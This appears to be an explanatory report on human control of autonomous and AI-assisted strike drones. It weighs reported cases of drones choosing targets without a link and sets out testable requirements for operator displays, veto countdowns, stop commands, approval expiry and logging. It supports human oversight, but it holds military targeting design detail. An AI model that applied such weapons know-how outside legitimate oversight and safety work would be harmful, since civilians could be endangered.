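| Ukrainian drones chose and attacked targets alone | one industry source who was not present | plausible but unconfirmed |
| They killed Russian soldiers | bodies found later, no recording | weak |
| They attacked because they had lost their link | some retellings, against the source's own words | probably wrong |
| Nobody was steering the drone in Zaporizhzhia | no antennas, no radio signals, similar intact drones | fairly strong |
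| Its software chose the final aim point | Ukrainian officials' reading of the code | moderate |
| That choice killed the three civilians | the drone hit a wall first | not supported |

Even if every claim in the table about autonomy were true, the two cases would show only that armies have used such weapons. They would not show how often the weapons pick wrong targets, because nobody outside the forces involved knows how many flights there were or what the drones hit.

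### Should a weapon choose targets without a link?

According to *Potrjeno*, Ukrainian officials defend their ban by arguing that human operators greatly reduce the risk of killing civilians or their own soldiers. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, takes a similar position on American weapons and holds that the reasons for human supervision are not only moral. Small Wars Journal adds a practical reason. A weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, so investigators struggle to establish whether an attack was lawful. In the Terminator test, for example, the unit had to send other drones to find out what had happened.

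Critics reply that such a rule lets an enemy disarm a force by jamming it. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change its ban, and his company's work gives him a stake in the decision. The Bulgarian article *Украински AI* reports that he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that for now needs a human only at the last stage. The Cipher Brief applies the earlier argument about slow defence to mass drone attacks, in which people may die if each interception has to wait for a person's approval.

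That argument is persuasive for interceptors, but it doesn't easily apply to ground attacks. An interceptor's targets are mostly unmanned aircraft on their way to attack people. If it wrongly holds fire, people may die within minutes, and if it wrongly attacks another drone, the loss is usually only equipment. The risks are almost the opposite for a drone hunting trucks behind the front, where a wrong attack may kill people and wrongly holding fire usually only spares a truck.

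Limits set before launch can replace an operator only if they keep wrong targets out of reach. If 900 of the 1,000 objects in the earlier roadside example were lawful targets instead of ten, as might happen in a front-line zone that civilians have left, 99.8% of the same software's proposals would be correct instead of 32%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what is in the area. Even in a zone without civilians, some soldiers will be wounded or trying to surrender, and software that recognises "a person" may not identify them as such.

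Limits also go out of date. A drone flying 100 miles at an assumed speed of 120 km/h takes about 80 minutes to arrive. If its link is dead, the commander's knowledge of the area is by then at least 80 minutes old, whereas a working satellite link would provide a picture about a second old. A time limit and a small search area reduce this problem, but refugees can enter even a small area in 80 minutes. An instruction to destroy everything in a zone limits where the weapon attacks but does not protect anyone inside the zone.

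One compromise is to let a jammed weapon finish attacking a target its operator has already selected, but not choose a new one. The 2012 American rule on lost communications set this limit. The compromise removes much of the advantage an enemy gains by jamming the last few hundred metres of the weapon's flight, and it shortens the period in which nobody can react from more than an hour to seconds. It does not help a force whose drones lose contact before an operator has seen any target.

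Armies can also make the link harder to break. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt. Unless the cable snaps, the operator can see the video feed and override the drone until impact. At short range, therefore, jamming doesn't force an army to choose between losing the weapon and letting it pick its own targets. Armies still face that choice with drones that fly 100 miles, because no such cable is long enough.

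## Requirements for the display and the override control

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* states that an operator who supervises an autonomous system needs situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for intervening, such as a communication link or a physical control. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, adds that an interface is an effective means of control only if it is easy to use and its operators are well trained. Engineers need more specific requirements, written so that a tester can determine whether a system fails them.

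The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) already provides much of the detail in its general safety rules for American unmanned systems. The rules are worded with "should", and a programme may depart from one if it records its reasons. The guide usually lets the programme set the pass marks. The pass marks suggested below fit the earlier ten-second example, and another weapon would need different ones.

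### Starting from the operator's decisions

In *Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams* (2007), Almirao, da Silva and colleagues at MIT started with the operator's decisions and worked out what each one required, rather than starting with the available data and looking for space on the screen. They imagined a team protecting a political convoy. Three operators each supervise several drones, a commander oversees the operators, and a separate strike team destroys the targets. Software on the drones flags possible targets, and the operators confirm or reject them.

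The researchers first listed the tasks in each phase of the mission, then drew a diagram of which events and decisions lead to which others. For each phase they wrote down what an operator must perceive, understand and predict. They expanded the hardest decisions into "decision ladders", which trace the steps from the first alert, through gathering information, to acting. Finally, they collected the resulting display requirements in a table. They chose this method because no such system existed yet, so they had no earlier design to copy or experienced users to interview.

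One decision ladder covers how the operator decides whether a drone has found a target. The operator must first judge whether the image is good enough, so the display has to show the angle and range at which the camera took it and let the operator request another. The operator then needs the software's classification, its confidence in the match, and pictures of similar objects for comparison. On the finished screen, the operator can accept, change or veto the classification.

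The table contains about 90 requirements, 16 of them about time. The 16 include the time since the software detected a target, how long a link has been down, and how long until a drone that has lost contact starts flying its safety route. The map covers unsearched areas in black and clears them as drones fly over. Almirao and colleagues write that the cleared areas would ideally fade back to black as the information ages.

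The operator needs to know both the time since detection and the age of the picture. If the software found a truck 30 seconds ago and the link delays the video by 1.2 seconds, the first figure is 30 seconds and the second is 1.2 seconds. This kind of analysis can identify the information a decision depends on, but it can't show whether operators decide better when they have it.

The same method gives a shorter list when applied to a veto. The operator has to know which vehicle the software has chosen, where it is now, whether anyone is near it, how much time is left to stop the attack, and whether a stop command has worked.

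### What the display must show

**Picture age.** The screen should show the current picture age and its range over about the last minute, for instance "1.2 s (1.1–1.9)", because a single figure doesn't show jitter. The 2021 Department of Defense guide suggests including a time stamp with the sensor data used to select a target, and a control station can calculate the age from that if its clock is synchronized with the sensor's. There is limited evidence that displaying the age helps operators, but the system needs the figure anyway to correct the countdown.

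Testers can check the displayed age of the picture by putting a clock in front of the camera. If the clock on the screen reads 12:00:03.4 when the one in the control room reads 12:00:04.6, the picture is 1.2 seconds old, including the delays in the camera and the screen. They should also freeze the video, because a system that recalculates the age only when a new frame arrives would keep displaying "1.2 s" as the picture gets older.

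**A corrected countdown.** The countdown should show how long the operator has left to press stop, so in the ten-second case it starts at 7. The system can measure the picture age of each message from its time stamp, but it has to forecast the delay of a command the operator has not yet sent. The forecast should be cautious, so if commands usually take 0.8 seconds but one in a hundred takes more than 2, the countdown should allow for 2 seconds and start at 5.8.

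The stop button must keep working after the countdown reaches zero if the countdown allows for a longer delay than usual. An operator who presses it 6.5 seconds after the proposal appears would still be in time if the command took the usual 0.8 seconds. At zero, the screen should therefore warn that a stop may come too late, without greying out the button. The guide doesn't mention a countdown, but it calls for an interface efficient enough for an abort to be completed "in the required timeframe".

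The display should draw each box on the video frame it was calculated from, to avoid the 12-metre error described earlier. A box that arrives 0.8 seconds before its frame therefore has to wait, but the control station can recover some of that time by sounding a tone as soon as the proposal arrives.

**Observed and predicted positions.** A solid box could show where the software saw the truck, and a dashed area where the truck may be when a command arrives. The area has to grow with the length of the prediction. For the accelerating truck described earlier, it needs a radius of about 6 metres after two seconds and 54 metres after six. If the dashed area covers a bus stop, the operator can see that the truck may be near it when the command arrives, which a small predicted box would not show. Almirao and colleagues similarly use colour to distinguish targets detected by the software (orange)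 from those confirmed by an operator (red).

**Link state and link-loss behaviour.** A display that shows only "connected" is inadequate, because a link can fail in one direction. If only the uplink fails, the video looks normal but stop commands don't reach the weapon. Suppose the control station sends a short signal every half second and the weapon returns a reply to each one. With the delays in the ten-second case, the weapon can detect a missing signal about 1.3 seconds after the uplink fails, but the operator's station may need 2.5 seconds because it has to wait for the missing reply. The weapon should therefore begin its link-loss behaviour without waiting for a command.

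The operator has to know what the system will do if the link is lost, so the screen should state it in plain words, such as "If link lost: hold fire". The guide already recommends that a system go to a safe state when contact is unexpectedly lost for a set time, and that the operator's display report the loss immediately.

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007), which the 2021 guide replaced, says that a system's response must show whether it received the operator's input and whether the input had the intended effect. The 2021 guide calls for "real-time" status as well as the commanded status, and for an acknowledgement when an operator cancels a command.

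In the ten-second case, "sent" can light up as soon as the operator presses stop, "received" after two seconds, and "carried out" after three. An operator who presses at the last possible moment would get the final confirmation 1.2 seconds after the missile was due to leave. Until "carried out" lights up, the operator should assume that the weapon is still live. The 2021 guide has a general rule that a system counts as unsafe until someone can verify that it is safe.

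| Display requirement | A test it could fail | In the US guides? |
|---|---|---|
| Picture age and recent range | Film a clock, then freeze the video. The age must be right to within 0.1 s and keep rising during the freeze. | partly, as time stamps |
| Corrected countdown | Send 300 stop commands over a varying link while the countdown is above zero. All must prevent the launch. | only indirectly |
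| Markings locked to their frame | Delay the box data by 0.8 s while two vehicles drive in line. The box must stay on the right one or disappear. | partly, as time stamps |
| Observed and predicted positions | Let the vehicles brake and turn. The true position must fall inside the dashed area 95% of the time. | not specifically |
| Link state and link-loss behaviour | Cut only the uplink. A warning must appear within 3 s, and operators must know what the weapon will do. | largely |
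| Sent, received, carried out | Block the command, then let it arrive but block the action. No stage may light up falsely. | yes |

### What the control must do

The guide recommends that every unmanned system have an abort function that puts the system into a safe state, and that designers include specific ways to test this function. Where appropriate and feasible, the abort function should also be separate from the AI software, so that a software fault can't block it, and it may need its own command path.

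**Holding fire should take one action.** The guide's example of an abort switch takes two actions in a fixed order, which prevents someone from triggering it by accident. This makes sense for destroying a drone but is less suitable for holding fire, which the operator can reverse. If the second action takes half a second, the operator in the ten-second case has 6.5 usable seconds instead of 7, and the share of vetoes that come too late rises from 13% to 17%.

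A better arrangement would be a large physical button with a raised rim, in the same place on every control station. A single press would hold fire, and resuming the attack would take two actions, so an accidental press could delay an attack but not start one.

The guide also recommends requiring at least two separate messages, in the right order, before a weapon fires. It makes the same recommendation for safety-significant commands in general, which could be read as including a stop. Requiring two messages for a stop would be a mistake on a poor link. If the link loses 5% of messages at random, a stop that depends on two messages fails almost 10% of the time, whereas one stop message sent three times fails about once in 8,000. Jamming would make the losses less random, so the repeated message would fail more often than that, but repeating it would still help.

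The system should interrupt larger transmissions to send a stop command, so that this small message doesn't have to wait for them to finish. If the uplink carries 100 kilobits per second and the control station has just begun to send a one-megabit map, a stop command that waits for the map will leave ten seconds later, when the ten-second window has already closed.

Jitter can also make commands arrive in the wrong order. Suppose an operator approves an attack and presses stop one second later. The approval takes 2 seconds to arrive and the stop only half a second, so the stop arrives first. A weapon that obeys whichever command arrived last would attack. The guide calls for systems to prioritise commands and process them in the correct sequence. Here, that means numbering the commands and letting a stop cancel every approval with a lower number.

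Veto mode should have a delay limit, above which the system stops treating the operator's silence as permission. The limit depends on how many vetoes have to succeed. With the reaction times given earlier, a 90% success rate requires giving the operator 7.6 seconds to react. Subtracting that and the machine's one-second response time from the ten-second window leaves 1.4 seconds for the round trip. The example link has a two-second round trip, so it would exceed the limit.

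In this case, no limit on delay could raise the success rate to 95%, because even with no delay the operator would succeed slightly less than 95% of the time. A commander who wants 95% has to lengthen the window or use consent mode.

The weapon has to measure the delay and switch out of veto mode itself, since an instruction from the control station would arrive late, just as a veto would. The switch should also apply to a countdown already in progress. If the delay hovers around the limit, the system could switch back and forth, making it easy for operators to forget which mode they are in. It should therefore return to veto mode only when the operator orders it to.

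**Approvals that expire.** Once the system falls back to consent mode, the danger is that approvals arrive late. According to the guide, an operator's approval of a target should have an expiry time that suits the mission, and designers should consider a time limit for all safety-significant commands. The clock should start when the camera records the picture, not when the operator presses the button. In the ten-second case, an operator who thinks for four seconds sends an approval that reaches the drone six seconds after the picture was recorded. A five-second limit would reject that approval if counted from the picture, but accept it if counted from the button press.

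The control station should log every button press and the screen as the operator saw it, including the boxes, countdown, mode and delay. The weapon should log when each command arrived and what the weapon did in response. Together, these logs can show whether an operator who "failed to stop" an attack still had a chance to, which would make it harder to blame someone when the deadline had already passed. Logging successful vetoes would also show how often overrides work, a figure missing from accident investigations. The guide suggests that designers consider keeping information such as a system's last known state, but for recovering from a failure rather than reconstructing a decision.

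| Control requirement | A test it could fail | In the US guides? |
|---|---|---|
| One action holds fire | Operators must find the button without looking away from the video, and nobody may press it by accident in 100 hours of simulated work. | partly; the example switch takes two actions |
| Priority and order | Fill the uplink with data, then deliver an earlier approval after the stop. The weapon must still hold. | yes |
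| Delay limit for veto mode | Raise the delay during a countdown. The weapon must not launch without approval. | only for lost contact |
| Approvals expire | Deliver an approval based on an old picture. The weapon must reject it and tell the operator. | yes, without a figure |
| Log | Give outsiders the logs of 20 staged attacks. They must work out when each operator could last have intervened. | partly |

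### Is there a numerical limit on delay?

It is unclear whether any public standard sets a maximum delay for AI-assisted targeting. The 2021 Department of Defense guide lists "latency issues" among the hazards that designers should protect against, and includes guidance that they should make sure delays in changing modes don't affect safety. Under the guide, lost contact should trigger a safe state after a "predefined time duration", which is left to the designers.

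A related US military standard, the *Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (MIL-STD-1472G, 2012), does set maximum response times for real-time systems, including fire control. If a computer will take more than one second to respond, it must indicate to the user that it is still processing. But this rule concerns the computer's response time, so a control station could comply by displaying "sent" immediately even if the command took five seconds to reach the weapon.

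If a limit on link delay exists, it may be in a technical standard such as NATO's STANAG 4586 for drone control systems, to which the guide refers designers. It may also be in the requirements for a particular weapon, which may be secret. A single delay limit for every weapon would be a poor rule because the tolerable delay depends on the veto window. A standard could instead require a minimum share of stop commands to take effect in time, and let each programme calculate its delay limit from that.

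### Clutter and completeness

An operator with seven seconds can't read every item on the screen, even if each has a reason to be there. The 90 requirements in the MIT study filled three screens, for operators who usually had more than seven seconds. Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI system's reasoning add complexity, which can compromise human control.

*Considerations of Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures & Control Stations* (Pankok, Bass and colleagues, 2017), a civil study, suggests one way to choose what to display. It sorts the information a remote pilot needs by how readily available it has to be, and recommends that some of it always stay on display. The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the study, but the recommendations are not agency policy. The study covers unarmed, fixed-wing drones heavier than 55 pounds in American airspace. The researchers consulted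 experienced pilots, emailed them storyboards of flights and used their comments to revise the list of information. They describe the work as a very early stage of design that still needs testing in simulators.

For a veto, the screen could always show the video with its markings, the mode, the countdown, the picture age, the link state with its link-loss behaviour, and the progress of any stop command. Fuel, routes and pictures of similar vehicles can appear only when the operator asks for them. An explanation of why the software chose the truck is most useful before the countdown starts, so if the operator is meant to read it, the system should propose the target earlier.

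Pankok and colleagues also found that, apart from handling lost links, pilots thought a drone needs little more automation than a crewed aircraft. The researchers note that this assumes "timely and accurate delivery of information". That assumption fails over a slow link, so a targeting display should keep the picture age and the corrected countdown, even though pilots in a cockpit manage without them.

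### False alarms

A warning about every unusual delay would soon annoy operators. If the system checks the link once a second and warns whenever the delay exceeds its 99th percentile, it will average 36 warnings an hour on a normal link. Operators are likely to ignore these warnings or get rid of them, like the pilot described earlier who set his lost-link timer to nearly the length of the mission.

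Waiting for a delay to last three seconds before warning the operator would remove most of the false alarms, but three seconds is nearly half of the usable time in the ten-second case. It would be better to warn at once, but only during an attack. Six ten-second countdowns an hour take up one minute in 60, which would reduce the 36 warnings to fewer than one. The real number would probably be higher, because jamming and heavy traffic tend to coincide with attacks, but those are the warnings an operator needs. At other times, the displayed range of the picture age can record the spikes silently.

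A display can also give too many or too few warnings about civilians near a target. If it highlights every possible civilian, operators may stop looking at the highlights, but if it highlights only those the software is sure about, operators may assume that a road with no highlights is empty. A test should therefore include civilians the software has marked, civilians it has missed, and highlights where there is nobody.

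### When holding fire is dangerous

When a communication link is too slow or has failed, holding fire is appropriate for a drone hunting trucks but not for a ship under missile attack. The 2021 Department of Defense guide gives two definitions of a safe state that conflict on this point. In the glossary, it is a state in which a system can do no harm to humans or other entities. In the main text, it is a state that poses an acceptable level of risk in the circumstances, and "weapons armed" counts as safe while a system is engaging a target. A missile defence battery that holds fire meets the first definition but might not meet the second.

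If Patriot crews had never fired in 2003, they would have spared two friendly aircraft and the three men who died in them, but let through at least eight ballistic missiles. "Hold" therefore can't be the right setting for every weapon. Those crews were beside their weapons, however, so the figures don't show how a battery with a failed link would perform.

The commander should choose in advance what the system does if the link is lost during each task, with "hold" as the default. An exception for defence should cover only incoming weapons, in a defined area, for a limited time. Even then, the system can mistake an aircraft for an incoming weapon, as Patriot did with the Tornado. Placing a second operator near the weapon would be safer than adding more exceptions.

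For attacks, the guide is stricter than the current directive on autonomous weapons. It recommends that if communications fail unexpectedly, a weapon should not select and engage targets unless an operator had already chosen them. The guide dates from 2021, when the older directive still contained this rule, and it can't override the current directive.

The choice of link-loss behaviour also affects the delay limit. When the delay exceeds this limit, a drone hunting trucks can switch to consent mode and, at worst, lose a target. A defensive system that does the same over an equally slow link may not receive approval in time, so "consent" can have the same effect as "hold".

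### One screen in the ten-second case

A drone in veto mode has selected a truck and will fire in ten seconds. The link is steady, with a picture age of 1.2 seconds and a command delay of 0.8 seconds. The commander has set the delay limit at 2.5 seconds, accepting that about one veto in six would come too late at that delay.

The video fills most of the screen. A solid box surrounds the truck, labelled "Launcher: tubes on rear deck". A dashed circle with a radius of 6 metres marks where the truck should be when a command sent now arrives, 30 metres further along the road. Large letters across the top read "VETO: will fire unless stopped", next to the countdown. A line at the bottom reads "Picture 1.2 s old (1.1–1.3). Link good. If link lost: hold fire". The stop button is on the desk, under the operator's right hand.

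Two seconds after the drone selects the truck, a bus turns onto the road.

| Time at the drone | Countdown | What the operator sees or does |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 7.0 | A tone sounds and the box appears around the truck |
| 3.2 s | 5.0 | The bus comes into the picture, without a box |
| 5.7 s | 2.5 | The operator presses stop, and the screen shows "Stop sent" |
| 7.7 s | 0.5 | "Drone has received stop" |
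| 8.7 s | none | "Holding fire" |

The drone had stopped at 7.5 seconds, before the screen confirmed that the drone had received the command. During the three seconds between the button press and the final message, the line across the top of the screen reads "Stopping: treat as live", because the operator can't yet know whether the command has worked.

If the message at 7.7 seconds had not appeared, the operator would have had half a second to press the button again. Few people could react that fast, so the control station repeats the stop command several times a second from the first press until the drone answers.
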